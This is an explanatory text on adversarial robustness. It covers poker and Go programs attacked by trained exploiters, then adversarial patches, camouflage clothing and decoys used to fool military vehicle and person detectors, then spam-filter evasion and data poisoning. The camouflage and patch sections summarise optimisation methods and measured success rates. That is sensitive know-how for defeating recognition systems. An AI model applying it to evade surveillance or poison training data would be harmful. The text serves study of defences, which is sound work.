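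Police at Los Angeles International Airport began scheduling patrols on this principle in 2007. Researchers at the University of Southern California built the program, ARMOR, which chose times and places for road checkpoints and dog patrols. It modelled the police as committing to a set of odds, which the attacker observes before choosing a target. The same group later built IRIS, which assigned US air marshals to flights, and PROTECT, which scheduled Coast Guard patrols, starting in Boston. Their use shows that the method can be applied to real rosters, but it is hard to tell how many attacks it has prevented, because attacks on airports are so rare that a year without one under ARMOR would probably have passed without one under the old schedule too.

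An equilibrium strategy randomises only among actions that do equally well against a competent opponent. Kuhn poker, a three-card game used as a test in *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026), is small enough to show this. Each player puts in one chip and receives a jack, queen or king, and the higher card wins. If the first player passes, the second may bet another chip. In equilibrium, the second player always bets with a king and bluffs with a jack one time in three. When a first player with a queen faces a bet, the second player therefore has a king three times out of four. The first player must pay one chip for a one-in-four chance of winning three, so calling and folding do equally well on average. If the second player bluffed more often, the first player could profit by always calling with a queen.

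The same strategy does not randomise where one action is plainly worse. A player who holds a jack and faces a bet always folds, since the jack cannot win. Calling one time in ten would make the player harder to predict, but each call would lose a chip and gain nothing.

Removing randomness from a strategy that needs it can look like an improvement. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes tests of Libratus, a program for two-player poker, against the previous leading program. An early version of Libratus lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is a forced bet used as a unit for measuring winnings). A version with further adjustments, such as dropping actions it would rarely have taken, won by 18 thousandths. The margins of error overlap, but Brown and Sandholm report that dropping rare actions generally helps against opponents that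 do not adjust. It also makes the program more predictable and therefore more exploitable. A developer who relied on matches against fixed opponents would probably have kept the change.

### Training against varied opponents

A program that trains only by self-play against its latest copy only has to beat that copy. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always switched to the best response to its latest version would cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and an opponent could fully exploit it at every step.

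Self-play can also teach a program habits that are useful only against copies of itself. In August 2017, OpenAI noticed that a new version of its one-against-one *Dota 2* program gave up a lot of health early in the game. The program had learned to bait its copies into attacking too aggressively. Further self-play removed the habit once the copies had learned to counter it.

One remedy is to keep old versions as opponents. Fictitious self-play draws opponents evenly from all earlier versions. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) choose the mixture by solving a game:

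1. Start with a small set of policies for each player.
2. Play each policy against each of the other player's policies and put the average results in a table.
3. Solve the table as a game, to get an equilibrium mixture of the existing policies for each player.
4. Train a best response to the opponent's mixture, add it to the set, and return to step 2.

If the set for rock-paper-scissors contains only rock, the first best response is paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of the new table is to play paper every time, and the next best response is scissors. With all three in the table, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No new policy can gain against that mixture, so the process ends with an exploitability of zero. But in a large game, step 4 finds only an approximate best response, and there may be far more useful policies than it is practical to train.

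League training, which DeepMind developed for its StarCraft program AlphaStar, uses three kinds of agent. Main agents play against themselves and all earlier agents in the league. Main exploiters train only to beat the main agents, while league exploiters train against all the earlier agents. Frozen copies of successful exploiters stay in the league, so the main agents have to learn to beat them during training, before an outside opponent tries similar attacks.

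A doctoral thesis by Zihan Ding of Princeton, also titled *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), compares these methods on the fighting game *Street Fighter II*. Ding and three colleagues first published the comparison at a conference in 2024. They trained agents by five methods, starting each from a policy first trained against the game's hardest built-in opponent. They then froze the best agents and trained an exploiter against each one until the exploiter stopped improving.

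| Training method | Training steps (left / right side) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right side) |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | – | 99% / 99% |
| Independent learning | 46m / 46m | 96% / 91% |
| Independent learning at two speeds | 51m / 46m | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262m / 244m | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176m / 161m | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 647m / 630m | 94% / 94% |

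The league and PSRO agents were harder to exploit than the agent trained only against the built-in opponent. But they did no better overall than independent learning, in which two agents train against each other's current version. The differences were mostly within the variation between repeated runs, and league training used about fourteen times as many steps. Human players could also beat the agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as holding a defensive posture and timing low kicks.

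Training against varied opponents made the agents stronger in ordinary play. The best left-side league agent had an Elo rating of 1,682, and the best independent learner had 1,082. That 600-point gap implies that the league agent would win about 97 per cent of their matches. Yet an exploiter beat the league agent almost as often as it beat the independent learner.

These results do not rule out that league training helps at a larger scale. Ding's team trained all its agents on one server with eight graphics processors, and the best agent for the right-hand side rated below the game's built-in opponent. The final win rates also do not measure how long each exploiter had to train, and the league agents may have taken longer to beat.

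Varying the game itself is a less resource-intensive way to broaden a program's experience. OpenAI (2018) reports that its first Dota program, in March 2017, could beat other programs but faltered against people. The company began randomising the health, speed and starting level of the game's characters during training, and the program started to beat human players. Later, when a test player kept beating the one-against-one version, OpenAI widened the randomisation and the player began to lose.

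This randomisation pushes the program into situations that self-play would seldom reach. It happens only in training, so it doesn't hide the finished program's choices. OpenAI gives no win rates for the test player and reports no comparison with a program that trained for longer, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the wider variation. Visitors to the tournament that August still found three ways to beat the program.

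### Libratus: repair during a match

Libratus played four specialist professionals in January 2017, over 20 days and 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Players can bet any whole number of dollars up to $20,000. To keep the calculation manageable, Libratus computed its basic strategy for a simplified game with fewer bet sizes. It could treat a bet of $101 as $100 without much harm, but if the nearest sizes in that game were $100 and $200, it might respond poorly to a bet of $150. The professionals could therefore look for bet sizes that it handled badly.

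By the third of the four betting rounds at the latest, Libratus stopped rounding the opponent's bets and worked out a new strategy that included the exact bet. Brown and Sandholm tested this on a version of poker small enough for them to compute exploitability exactly, and exploitability fell from 1,465 to 119 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

Libratus also varied its own bet sizes from hand to hand in this later stage, so the professionals had to keep adapting to new ones. Sandholm explains in *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* that the program added noise to the set of sizes before solving the rest of the hand. This randomness was relatively safe because Libratus solved the game again around whichever sizes it had drawn.

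In the first two rounds Libratus normally kept to its prepared strategy, so some rounding errors remained. Each night it selected several opening-round bet sizes based on how often the professionals had used them while probing for gaps and how far they were from the sizes it had prepared. It calculated responses to these bets overnight and added those that were ready by morning.

Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands and beat each of the four players individually. It is unclear how much the nightly repairs contributed, because Libratus did not play a similar match without them. The repairs mostly did not assume that future opponents would bet as these four had, so they should work against anyone. Libratus also prepared some responses to particular bet sizes that relied more on the opponent's habits, but it used them only if the opponent chose that bet size most of the time.

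### Three defences for KataGo

Libratus could calculate a near-equilibrium response to a missing bet size. KataGo's developers had no equivalent method for judging rings of stones, so they had to teach the network from examples. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each. They used the attack method of Wang and colleagues and started each attacker from an earlier one instead of an untrained network.

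KataGo's developers began by starting a small share of the program's self-play games from hand-picked positions based on the ring attack. The share was 0.08 per cent from December 2022, and they later raised it to a few tenths of a per cent. The original attacker stopped winning, but Tseng and colleagues beat the December 2023 network with a modified ring attack and a new "gift attack". In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. An attacking group that had seemed dead then survives.

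In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to its training. By May, the modified ring attack's win rate had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift attack's from 91 per cent to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which built a larger, elongated ring and won 75 per cent of games against the May network.

For their second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds of attack and retraining themselves. In each round KataGo trained until it could beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. Games against the attacker made up 18 per cent of KataGo's training, and the rest was ordinary self-play.

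The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits per move.

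The table gives results for the new attackers. The computing figures come from the longer version of the study, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), and are measured in days of work by one V100 graphics processor. They include the computing used for the earlier attackers from which each new one started.

| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute in GPU-days (share of the program's own) |
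|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Modified ring | 4,096 | 65% | 4,476 (13%) |
| | | 65,536 | 27% | |
| | Gift | 512 | 91% | 1,865 (6%) |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 3,671 (9%) |
| | | 65,536 | 56% | |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Last attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 7,337 (26%) |
| | | 65,536 | 42% | |
| | Separate "atari" ring attack | 512 | 81% | 1,401 (5%) |
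| | | 4,096 | 4% | |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring | 65,536 | 78% | 2,632 (467%) |

Adapting the original ring attack to beat the transformer took about 410 GPU-days. That is large relative to the transformer's own training only because the transformer took just 563 GPU-days to train.

### Why closing one hole left others

Tseng and colleagues point out that a human amateur can defend against all of these attacks almost every time. Someone who understands why a ring is in danger can recognise the danger whatever the ring's size and shape. KataGo seems to have learned something narrower from its extra training. In the nine-round series, every attacker captured a ring, but the rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. Each difference was slight to a human but enough to beat a network that had just learned to stop the previous version.

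Retraining may have removed some variants without affecting the rest. Unlike the original attack, the modified attack on the December 2023 network nearly always built the same shape inside the ring. The researchers suspect it did so because fewer shapes still worked. If so, retraining against that attack would teach KataGo about one more shape.

The transformer's defeat makes it unlikely that convolutional networks alone cause the weakness. The original attacker won 2.5 per cent of games against the transformer without further training. Tseng and colleagues think the more likely cause is self-play, in which a program that misjudges rings plays only against opponents that misjudge them in the same way. A network that combines the two designs might still help. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that one such network greatly reduced the ring attack's success rate, from an average of 70 per cent. But Tseng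 and colleagues note that this test used a set of existing ring positions, which is easier to pass than a test against an attacker trained against the new network.

In 2026 KataGo's developers released transformer networks of their own. *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings in complicated fights. These gains are in ordinary play, where the original KataGo was already superhuman.

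### What the defences cost each side

The defences made some attacks harder. Against the undefended KataGo, the original attacker won most games even at the deepest search settings. Against the version retrained over nine rounds, the separate atari attack won often at 512 visits but almost never at 4,096, and its progress at the higher setting had stalled by the end of training. Another new attacker won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but also failed at high settings. Only the last attacker remained effective against deep search, and it took more than three times as much computing as the original.

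The compute needed for an attack did not rise with every repair, however. The modified ring attack on the December 2023 network took 1,098 GPU-days beyond those already spent on the earlier attacker it started from. The attack on the better-trained May 2024 network started from the same attacker and took only 293. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training for the first attack happened to settle on a narrow form that was difficult to improve. With some luck, an attacker who can build on earlier work may therefore find the next weakness with relatively little compute.

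The defender has an advantage once an attack is known. Teaching KataGo to beat a particular attacker took much less computing than training the attacker, and in the nine-round series the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defences. This helps a developer who sees each attack soon after it appears, but is less helpful to one who has to discover attacks in advance, because that developer must also supply the computing to train the attackers.

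Retraining may also weaken ordinary play. After nine rounds, the defended KataGo lost 66 per cent of its games to the undefended version when both used 4,096 visits. The time spent on odd positions may have caused this, but the researchers had also switched off several features of KataGo's normal training to simplify the experiment. KataGo's developers, who devoted well under 1 per cent of self-play games to such positions, continued to produce stronger networks.

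### Adapting to an opponent's habits

An equilibrium strategy protects its user but passes up gains against weak opponents. Suppose the drone's operators learn that an interceptor goes left 70 per cent of the time. By always breaking right they would gain 0.4 per encounter, but they would lose 1 per encounter once the interceptor's crew noticed and always went right. If the crew has noticed in a fraction f of encounters, the average result is 0.4(1 − f) − f, which is positive only when f is below about 29 per cent. Breaking right three times in four would halve both the gain and the loss but leave the break-even point unchanged.

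AlphaExploitem, a poker program built by Murgoci and colleagues, is designed to estimate when such a gamble is worthwhile. It adjusts its play using a record of all earlier hands against its current opponent. It trained against strong versions of itself, a range of its older versions, and deliberately flawed players, such as one that almost always raises and one that almost always folds.

In Leduc poker, the program won 1.10 big blinds per hand against the flawed players it had trained against and 1.16 against others it had never met. When the researchers hid the earlier hands from it, it won only 0.54 and 0.52. The program also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium policy, which the researchers take as a sign that it had not given up sound play to make these gains.

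Breaking even against an equilibrium policy is a weak test of safety, because such a policy does not adapt to exploit its opponent's habits. The drone that always breaks left would pass the same test. Most of the flawed players had fixed habits and did not react to AlphaExploitem's play either. A harder test would freeze AlphaExploitem and train an attacker against it over whole sessions. AlphaExploitem changes its play from hand to hand by a fixed rule, which an attacker could learn. The attacker might fold too often while the stakes were small, wait for AlphaExploitem to start bluffing more, and then call the bluffs.

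Brown and Sandholm largely avoided this risk by not having Libratus exploit its opponents. They say that exploiting an opponent exposes a player to being exploited, except when the player uses one of a family of conservative methods. Libratus used a related idea within single hands. Sandholm explains that if the opponent had already made a costly mistake, the program could risk giving back up to the amount the mistake had cost in some situations to play better in others. Even if the opponent then responded perfectly, Libratus would do no worse than under its prepared strategy.

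## How a changed appearance defeats automated recognition

A recogniser's training images fix what it will accept as a truck, but the opponent chooses how the truck looks on the day.

An opponent can defeat automated recognition by giving the target an appearance unlike anything in the training data, covering part of it with a pattern optimised to lower the recogniser's score, or leaving it alone and putting out decoys that copy its signature. The first two methods mostly cause missed targets, while decoys cause false alarms. A new appearance requires only a guess about the training data, and a decoy requires knowledge of the real target, but an optimised pattern requires access to the recogniser or to something that behaves like it.

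### An appearance the model never saw

In *Four Battlegrounds*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how a squad of US Marines beat a person detector. *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* (Task & Purpose, January 2023) gives the main details. DARPA was developing the detector to warn infantry squads of people approaching them in cities. For six days, Marines walked around in front of it to supply training data. On the seventh, the developers challenged them to touch the detector's robot without being detected.

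The detector missed all eight Marines. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind a fir tree that he had stripped and held in front of him. Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Scharre that you could hear the pair in the box giggling.

These tricks probably worked for different reasons. The somersaulting Marines were in plain view, but their poses were out of distribution because the detector's training data came from six days of walking. The box hid the people inside, so the detector had no person to recognise. A human sentry would have guessed that someone was inside a box moving across open ground, but training the detector on more images of people, in any pose, would not have enabled it to infer this.

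The story is good evidence that a detector can fail this way, but it is little evidence of how often. Only eight people took part, some of them in pairs, and the account does not give the share of ordinary walkers that the detector would have caught that day. The Marines also had an advantage that an enemy would lack, because they had apparently supplied the training data themselves and so knew that it showed people walking. Russian crews who paint stripes on their trucks, for example, have to guess what the software was trained on.

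Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not indicate what AI could do by 2023. A detector trained on more varied data might well recognise a somersault. But he expected edge cases to remain because people in a conflict keep finding new ways to behave.

### A pattern optimised against the model

A detector gives each candidate object a score and reports the object if its score passes a threshold. To make an adversarial patch, an attacker starts with an arbitrary pattern, calculates which small changes would lower the score, makes them, and repeats.

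Early attacks of this kind altered every pixel of a digital image. Doing that to a military system would require breaking into the network that carries its images. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report from the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues point out that an intruder with such access could do more damage in other ways. A patch changes the scene itself, so the attacker does not need access to the camera or its network.

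The patch must then work in images that nobody has taken yet. Attackers therefore look for the pattern with the lowest average score over many simulated conditions:

δ* = argmin_δ E[ s(δ, x, v, l, p) ]

Here δ is the pattern and s is the detector's score for the target, which depends on the scene x, the viewpoint v, the lighting l and the way printing alters the colours, p. E is the average over random draws of these conditions, and δ* is the pattern that minimises the average score. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) uses a version of this objective that also penalises patterns a printer could not reproduce.

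A pattern designed to hide any vehicle from any viewpoint is less effective in a given image than one fitted to that image. Shrestha and colleagues tested both kinds in simulation against a segmentation model, which labels every pixel in an image instead of drawing boxes around objects. When they fitted a separate decal to each of 24 images, the model lost the vehicle every time, and 47 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal disappeared from its output. A single decal designed for all vehicles and viewpoints succeeded in 58 per cent of the same images and removed only 6.5 per cent of those pixels. A pattern that hides a vehicle in one image may therefore fail in the next frame.

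### What the attacker has to know

An attacker with white-box access can calculate directly how each change to the pattern would affect the score. An attacker without this access can try a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute model, optimising a pattern against it, and hoping that the pattern also fools the real target.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much less effective an attack is when the attacker knows less. Their target was a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 images, each 32 pixels square and showing one of ten kinds of object, such as a dog or a truck. The network classified 73 per cent of unaltered images correctly. The researchers then attacked it at five levels of attacker knowledge.

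| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The complete model | 8% | 65 |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% | 63 |
| The design only | 15% | 58 |
| The training data only | 16% | 57 |
| Neither | 18% | 55 |

An attacker with no inside knowledge reduced the network's accuracy nearly as much as one with a copy of the model. Random guessing among ten classes is right 10 per cent of the time, so either attack would have made the network almost useless.

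This is weak evidence about fielded recognisers, because the attacker in the test lost unusually little by not knowing the target. The uninformed attacker still trained its substitute model on small images of the same ten kinds of object, and it guessed the design wrongly only by using a smaller network of the same type. Zhang and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that the substitute came out very similar to the target. The attacks also altered every pixel digitally, and the target was a simple network, chosen for speed, that was much less accurate than the best public models. An army facing an unknown recogniser might not know its sensor or its list of classes, and its pattern would have to work when seen through a real camera. The researchers recommend that the Pentagon run similar tests on its own models.

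Later work on larger detectors confirms that patterns can work on detectors they were not designed for, but the results are erratic. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, designed clothing to hide people from drones and tested it in simulation on eight detectors. A pattern optimised against Faster R-CNN hid the wearer from it 93 per cent of the time, and from the other seven between 40 and 96 per cent of the time. A pattern optimised against YOLOv8 worked 67 per cent of the time on that detector, 79 per cent on Mask R-CNN, and only 14 per cent on YOLOv9, a later detector in the YOLO family.

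An attacker who cannot try a pattern on the real target would not know which of these results to expect. The attacker is less uncertain if the defender has adapted a public detector, because the attacker can download the same detector and start from it.

### Decoys that copy a real signature

A decoy maker needs to know how the real object appears to the sensor, but does not need to know anything about the recognition software. An army can measure that appearance by pointing a similar sensor at its own equipment. The decoy has to match only what the sensor records, so a painted wooden truck may fool a camera but not a thermal imager.

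Suppose an area contains 10 missile launchers and 40 decoys, and the recogniser flags 90 per cent of each. It raises 45 alarms, of which 9 are real, so analysts must check five sites for every launcher they find. Russia imposes a similar burden on Ukraine's defenders by sending decoy drones alongside armed ones.

Zhang and colleagues describe decoys as a way to overwhelm the people who review a recogniser's alarms, perhaps until the reviewers have to ignore the recogniser, but the paper tests no decoys. They also note that decoys give the defender new training examples. A recogniser can learn from these examples to tell a decoy from a launcher if the two differ somewhere in the sensor's data. If they don't, a recogniser that learns to reject decoys will reject launchers equally often.

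### Printed patterns on vehicles and clothes

Patterns that work in digital tests often lose much of their effect in print. Zhang and colleagues had full knowledge of the three detectors they were attacking, and their patches cut detection almost to zero in digital tests. They also attached printed patches to a Jeep and drove it through foliage and high desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). At low altitude, the patches confused the detectors, for example by making the Jeep register as two objects. Above about 100 feet (30 metres), the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect stopped.

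The flights used only one vehicle, and the report gives no success rates for them. The detectors were also poorly suited to the task, since none had a category for Jeeps and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch. The result is still surprising, because full knowledge of the detectors should have helped the attacker.

Zhang and colleagues add that even a patch that worked in 99 per cent of frames would expose the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds in video at 30 frames a second, which might be enough to track it. This assumes that the detector's errors in successive frames are unrelated. They are more likely to come in runs, since the angle and lighting barely change between frames, so the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer at a time.

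More recent tests have gone better for the attacker. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, put printed patches on three real cars and filmed them from a height of about 40 metres in a side street and from a drone about 60 metres above a car park. They too had full access to the detector. With a patch on the roof, the detector's average score for the car fell to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level in the street, and to between 21 and 75 per cent in the car park.

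These figures measure confidence, and a car with a reduced score may still pass the detection threshold. Woo and Lee also found that digital tests did not predict which placement would work best in the street. Patches laid around the car reduced its score most in the digital tests, by 86 per cent, but in the street they reduced it by 57 per cent in one test and 25 per cent in another. They suggest that small errors in placement and changes in viewpoint matter more when the pattern is beside the car than when it moves with the car.

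The strongest physical results involve clothes. In *AdvTiles* (2026), Wang, Long and colleagues, whose team included researchers from the Chinese Academy of Military Science, printed an optimised camouflage pattern on a shirt and trousers. The wearer evaded detection more than 90 per cent of the time from most directions around the body, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. Yan and colleagues used a drone to film one person outdoors, in varied poses, wearing clothes the researchers had printed. They also report strong results against five detectors, but not how often those detectors missed the same person in ordinary clothes.

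### Allowing for the effect of any object at all

Detectors miss some people and vehicles whatever they are wearing or carrying. Anything large that covers part of a target can also make it harder to recognise, even if nobody optimised it. A size-matched control measures this effect. The researchers place a plain or unoptimised pattern of the same size in the same position, count how often the detector fails, and subtract:

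net success = failure rate with the optimised pattern − failure rate with the control

Shrestha and colleagues did this for every model they attacked in simulation. They counted only vehicles that the model had found before they added anything. Their control was the ordinary cargo marking from which they developed the optimised decal. The table shows results for four detectors, using the decal restricted to printable colours.

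| Detector | Failures with optimised decal | Failures with control | Net success | Control as share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 5.1% | 3.4% | 1.7 points | 67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.9% | 1.1% | 1.8 points | 38% |
| FCOS | 5.3% | 4.9% | 0.4 points | 92% |
| YOLOv8n | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.5 points | 90% |

For three of the four detectors, most of the apparent success came from having any marking on the vehicle. The study's summary omits the exception, Faster R-CNN, for which the control accounts for only about a third of the failures. But the net effect was under two percentage points in every case.

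The optimised decal clearly outperformed the control against two segmentation models, so the weak results against detectors do not mean that such patterns never work. Against SegFormer-B0, one of the two models that the researchers used to design the decal, the optimised version succeeded 12.7 per cent of the time and the control 0.1 per cent. Against another segmentation model, DeepLabv3, the figures were 77 and 17 per cent, although that model had found only 27 per cent of the vehicles to begin with.

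A random patch also accounted for part of the effect in the digital tests by Woo and Lee. An optimised roof patch cut the detector's mean average precision from 56 to 6 out of 100, a score that is higher when a detector finds objects without raising false alarms. A random patch on the roof cut it to 20, nearly three quarters of the same fall. When the effect was measured by the detector's confidence, the random patch accounted for about two fifths of it. The physical test compared cars only with and without the optimised patches, so some of the drop in confidence may have come from having a large sheet of paper on the roof.

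### How distance, angle and printing weaken a pattern

A camera records one colour for each pixel, averaging everything that falls within it. If each pixel covers 5 centimetres, a pattern 2 metres wide spans 40 pixels. At twice the distance, it spans 20 and occupies a quarter as many pixels in total. Fine detail disappears first. The vehicle's outline is coarser than the details of the pattern, so it stays recognisable at greater distances, as it did in the RAND flights.

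In simulated views from almost directly overhead, the decal designed by Shrestha and colleagues defeated SegFormer-B0 in 69 per cent of cases at heights of 19 to 30 metres, but in only 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. The control's rate stayed close to zero throughout, so the drop reflects the decal itself becoming less effective. Each rate comes from fewer than 70 views of the same three vehicles.

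The height at which a pattern stops working also depends on the camera. A longer lens or a sharper camera puts more pixels on the target, which helps the detector but also makes the pattern visible again. This may partly explain why Woo and Lee still saw an effect at 60 metres when RAND's patches had stopped working at 30.

For clothing, the distances are much shorter. In simulations by Wang, Long and colleagues, the success rate of their optimised pattern fell from 96 per cent at 3 metres to 61 per cent at 9 metres. The rate for random camouflage rose from 17 to 32 per cent over the same range, presumably because distant people are harder to detect whatever they wear. The optimised pattern's advantage therefore fell from 79 percentage points to 29.

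Viewing angle matters because a flat pattern looks compressed from the side. A roof decal seen at 60 degrees from the vertical appears half as long as from directly above. The decal's success rate against SegFormer-B0 fell from 29 per cent within 10 degrees of the vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. Clothing covers the wearer on all sides, which helps to explain why the *AdvTiles* pattern kept working from most directions. Lighting affected the decal less, with success rates between 11 and 17 per cent at three times of day.

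Printing has less predictable effects. Shrestha and colleagues printed a colour chart, scanned it, and found that the printed colours were 46 per cent less vivid than those requested. Limiting the decal to the printer's real colours made it more effective against three of six standard segmentation models and less effective against two of the four detectors, so a defender can't rely on the printer to weaken an attack. Requiring the decal to also avoid fine detail and resemble an ordinary cargo marking weakened the attack much more, cutting its success against SegFormer-B0 from 4.2 to 0.1 per cent in a matched comparison.

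### Twenty-one photographs of model vehicles

Shrestha and colleagues then printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles, and photographed each with and without it. They scaled the distances so that the models looked as large as full-size vehicles would from the air. In 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights, the detector found the vehicle every time, with or without the decal.

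The decal failed in all 21 trials, but its true success rate could still be above zero. If it worked at a rate p, the chance of 21 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^21, which drops to 5 per cent when p is 0.133, the researchers' upper bound. Their simulated rate for near-overhead views was 0.121, and at that rate the decal would still fail 21 times in a row about 7 per cent of the time. They estimate that distinguishing that rate from zero would take around a hundred pairs.

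Even the bound of 0.133 may be too low, because it was calculated as if the 21 pairs were independent, and they came from only seven camera positions. At six of these, the decal changed the detector's average score by about 0.01 at most, and at the seventh it lowered the average by 0.15, so photographs from the same position probably tend to agree. If they always agreed, the 21 pairs would amount to seven trials, and the upper bound would be 0.35.

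The decal succeeded once, in a photograph taken from closer than the simulated range, so the researchers left that photograph out of the calculation. One success proves little, but it fits the finding from simulation that patterns work best close up.

The simulation had also predicted very little effect for this physical test, which used RetinaNet. The decal's net success against that model in simulation was only 1.7 points. The researchers could not repeat the test with a segmentation model, because the one they tried outlined the model vehicles too poorly even without a decal. They warn against applying their bound to full-size vehicles outdoors.

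Shrestha and colleagues cite two earlier studies in support, but neither adds much. Five of the researchers who wrote the RAND report also wrote one of them, so it is hardly independent of that report. Woo and Lee wrote the other, and they concluded that patches do transfer to the physical world.

| Physical test | Target | Result | Compared with an unoptimised pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Jeep, filmed from up to 120 m | Effect gone above about 30 m | No |
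| Woo and Lee | Three cars, from about 40 and 60 m | Scores fell to 20–75% of normal with roof patches | No |
| Wang, Long and colleagues | People, indoors and outdoors | Over 90% evasion from most directions | Yes |
| Yan and colleagues | One person, filmed by drone | Strong evasion of five detectors | No |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Two model vehicles, scaled to 21–49 m | No successes in 21 pairs | No |

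The results conflict less than they seem to. The clothing covered most of the target and worked best against detectors its designers could study, and the simulated tests placed it no more than 9 metres from the camera. A vehicle patch covers one surface and has to work from tens of metres away. There is fairly good evidence that optimised clothing can defeat a known detector at close range. For vehicles seen from the air, no test has yet combined full-size targets, a plain patch for comparison and a count of missed vehicles, so the size of the threat is still uncertain.

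Zhang and colleagues concluded that simpler methods of hiding are often cheaper and more effective than optimised patterns. They compared the two directly using software that identified speakers from their voices with 82 per cent accuracy. An optimised alteration to the recordings cut accuracy to 70 per cent, while added static cut it to 56 per cent and a lower sampling rate to 32 per cent. The comparison was somewhat unfair because the optimised attack was meant for software that transcribes speech, but the Marines' cardboard box supports the same conclusion.

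### Why radar is different

Printed patterns and fresh paint barely affect a radar signature, which is one reason to combine sensors. Imaging radar builds a picture from the echoes of its pulses, so an opponent can alter the picture only by changing the echoes, for example with metal reflectors or a transmitter.

Zhang and colleagues tested reflectors in simulation. They trained a detector to find and identify ten types of military vehicle in radar scenes, and it reached a mean average precision of 57. Adding the bright echo of a reflector to the centre of each vehicle reduced this to 32, but reflectors scattered at random around the scene had no effect. After they retrained the detector on images with reflectors on the vehicles, its score recovered to 56.

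A reflector also shows up as a bright spot, which may draw an analyst's attention to the vehicle it was supposed to hide. Transmitters are more flexible, since they can add noise or false objects anywhere in the image, but they require accurate tracking of the radar. They can also deceive a human analyst, because they corrupt the image before it reaches any recognition software. An opponent who can deceive the analyst has little reason to design a signal that fools only the software.

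## Defending a recognition system against deliberate deception

Spam filters were among the first learned recognisers to face opponents who studied them. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out that a filter's performance can fall quickly once it is in use, because senders learn to defeat it. At the time, the only remedy was for engineers to keep rebuilding the filter by hand. Dalvi and colleagues instead treated filtering as a game, working out how a sender would best disguise messages and then building the filter that performs best against those disguises.

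Suppose a filter scores each message and blocks anything that scores 5 or more. Spam normally scores 7, but senders find a disguise that lowers its score to 4. A filter trained on old mail will deliver the disguised spam, because nearly every message that used to score 4 was legitimate. A developer who anticipates the disguise will also count the spam that would have scored 7 but now scores 4. If a day's mail contains 50 legitimate messages that score 4 and 200 disguised spam messages, a message with that score has an 80% chance of being spam.

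A filter may still be wrong to block a disguised message. If losing an honest message is ten times as bad as delivering a piece of spam, blocking everything that scores 4 does as much harm as delivering 500 pieces of spam, and stops only 200. The filter should let these messages through, so the disguise works even though the developer predicted it.

Dalvi and colleagues built a filter that did much better in tests on spam than one trained in the ordinary way, but their method assumed that senders knew the filter perfectly. A year later, Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called this assumption unrealistic and asked how much an attacker would need to find out. They studied linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature of a message, and showed that an attacker can efficiently learn enough to get past such a filter without knowing all of it. Secrecy is therefore weak protection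 for a simple filter that attackers can probe.

### Evasion and poisoning

NIST's guide *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) separates evasion attacks from poisoning attacks. In evasion, an attacker alters the inputs to a finished model, for example by disguising spam or printing a pattern on a car roof. In poisoning, an attacker interferes with training, usually by adding or changing training examples. Poisoning can make a model worse at everything, change its answer for a few chosen inputs, or plant a "backdoor", a pattern that triggers a wrong answer whenever it appears.

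The guide cites a 2008 attack on spam filters in which spam contained many words from legitimate mail. A filter that trained on these messages began to block legitimate mail too. An opponent in the field cannot poison a recogniser while it is not being trained, but may be able to when its owner retrains it on field data.

Real evasion is often crude. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that passed uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers identified 100 pages that attackers had altered to escape detection. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimised patterns. The most widely studied defence, however, prepares a model mainly for optimised changes.

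### Training on the worst case

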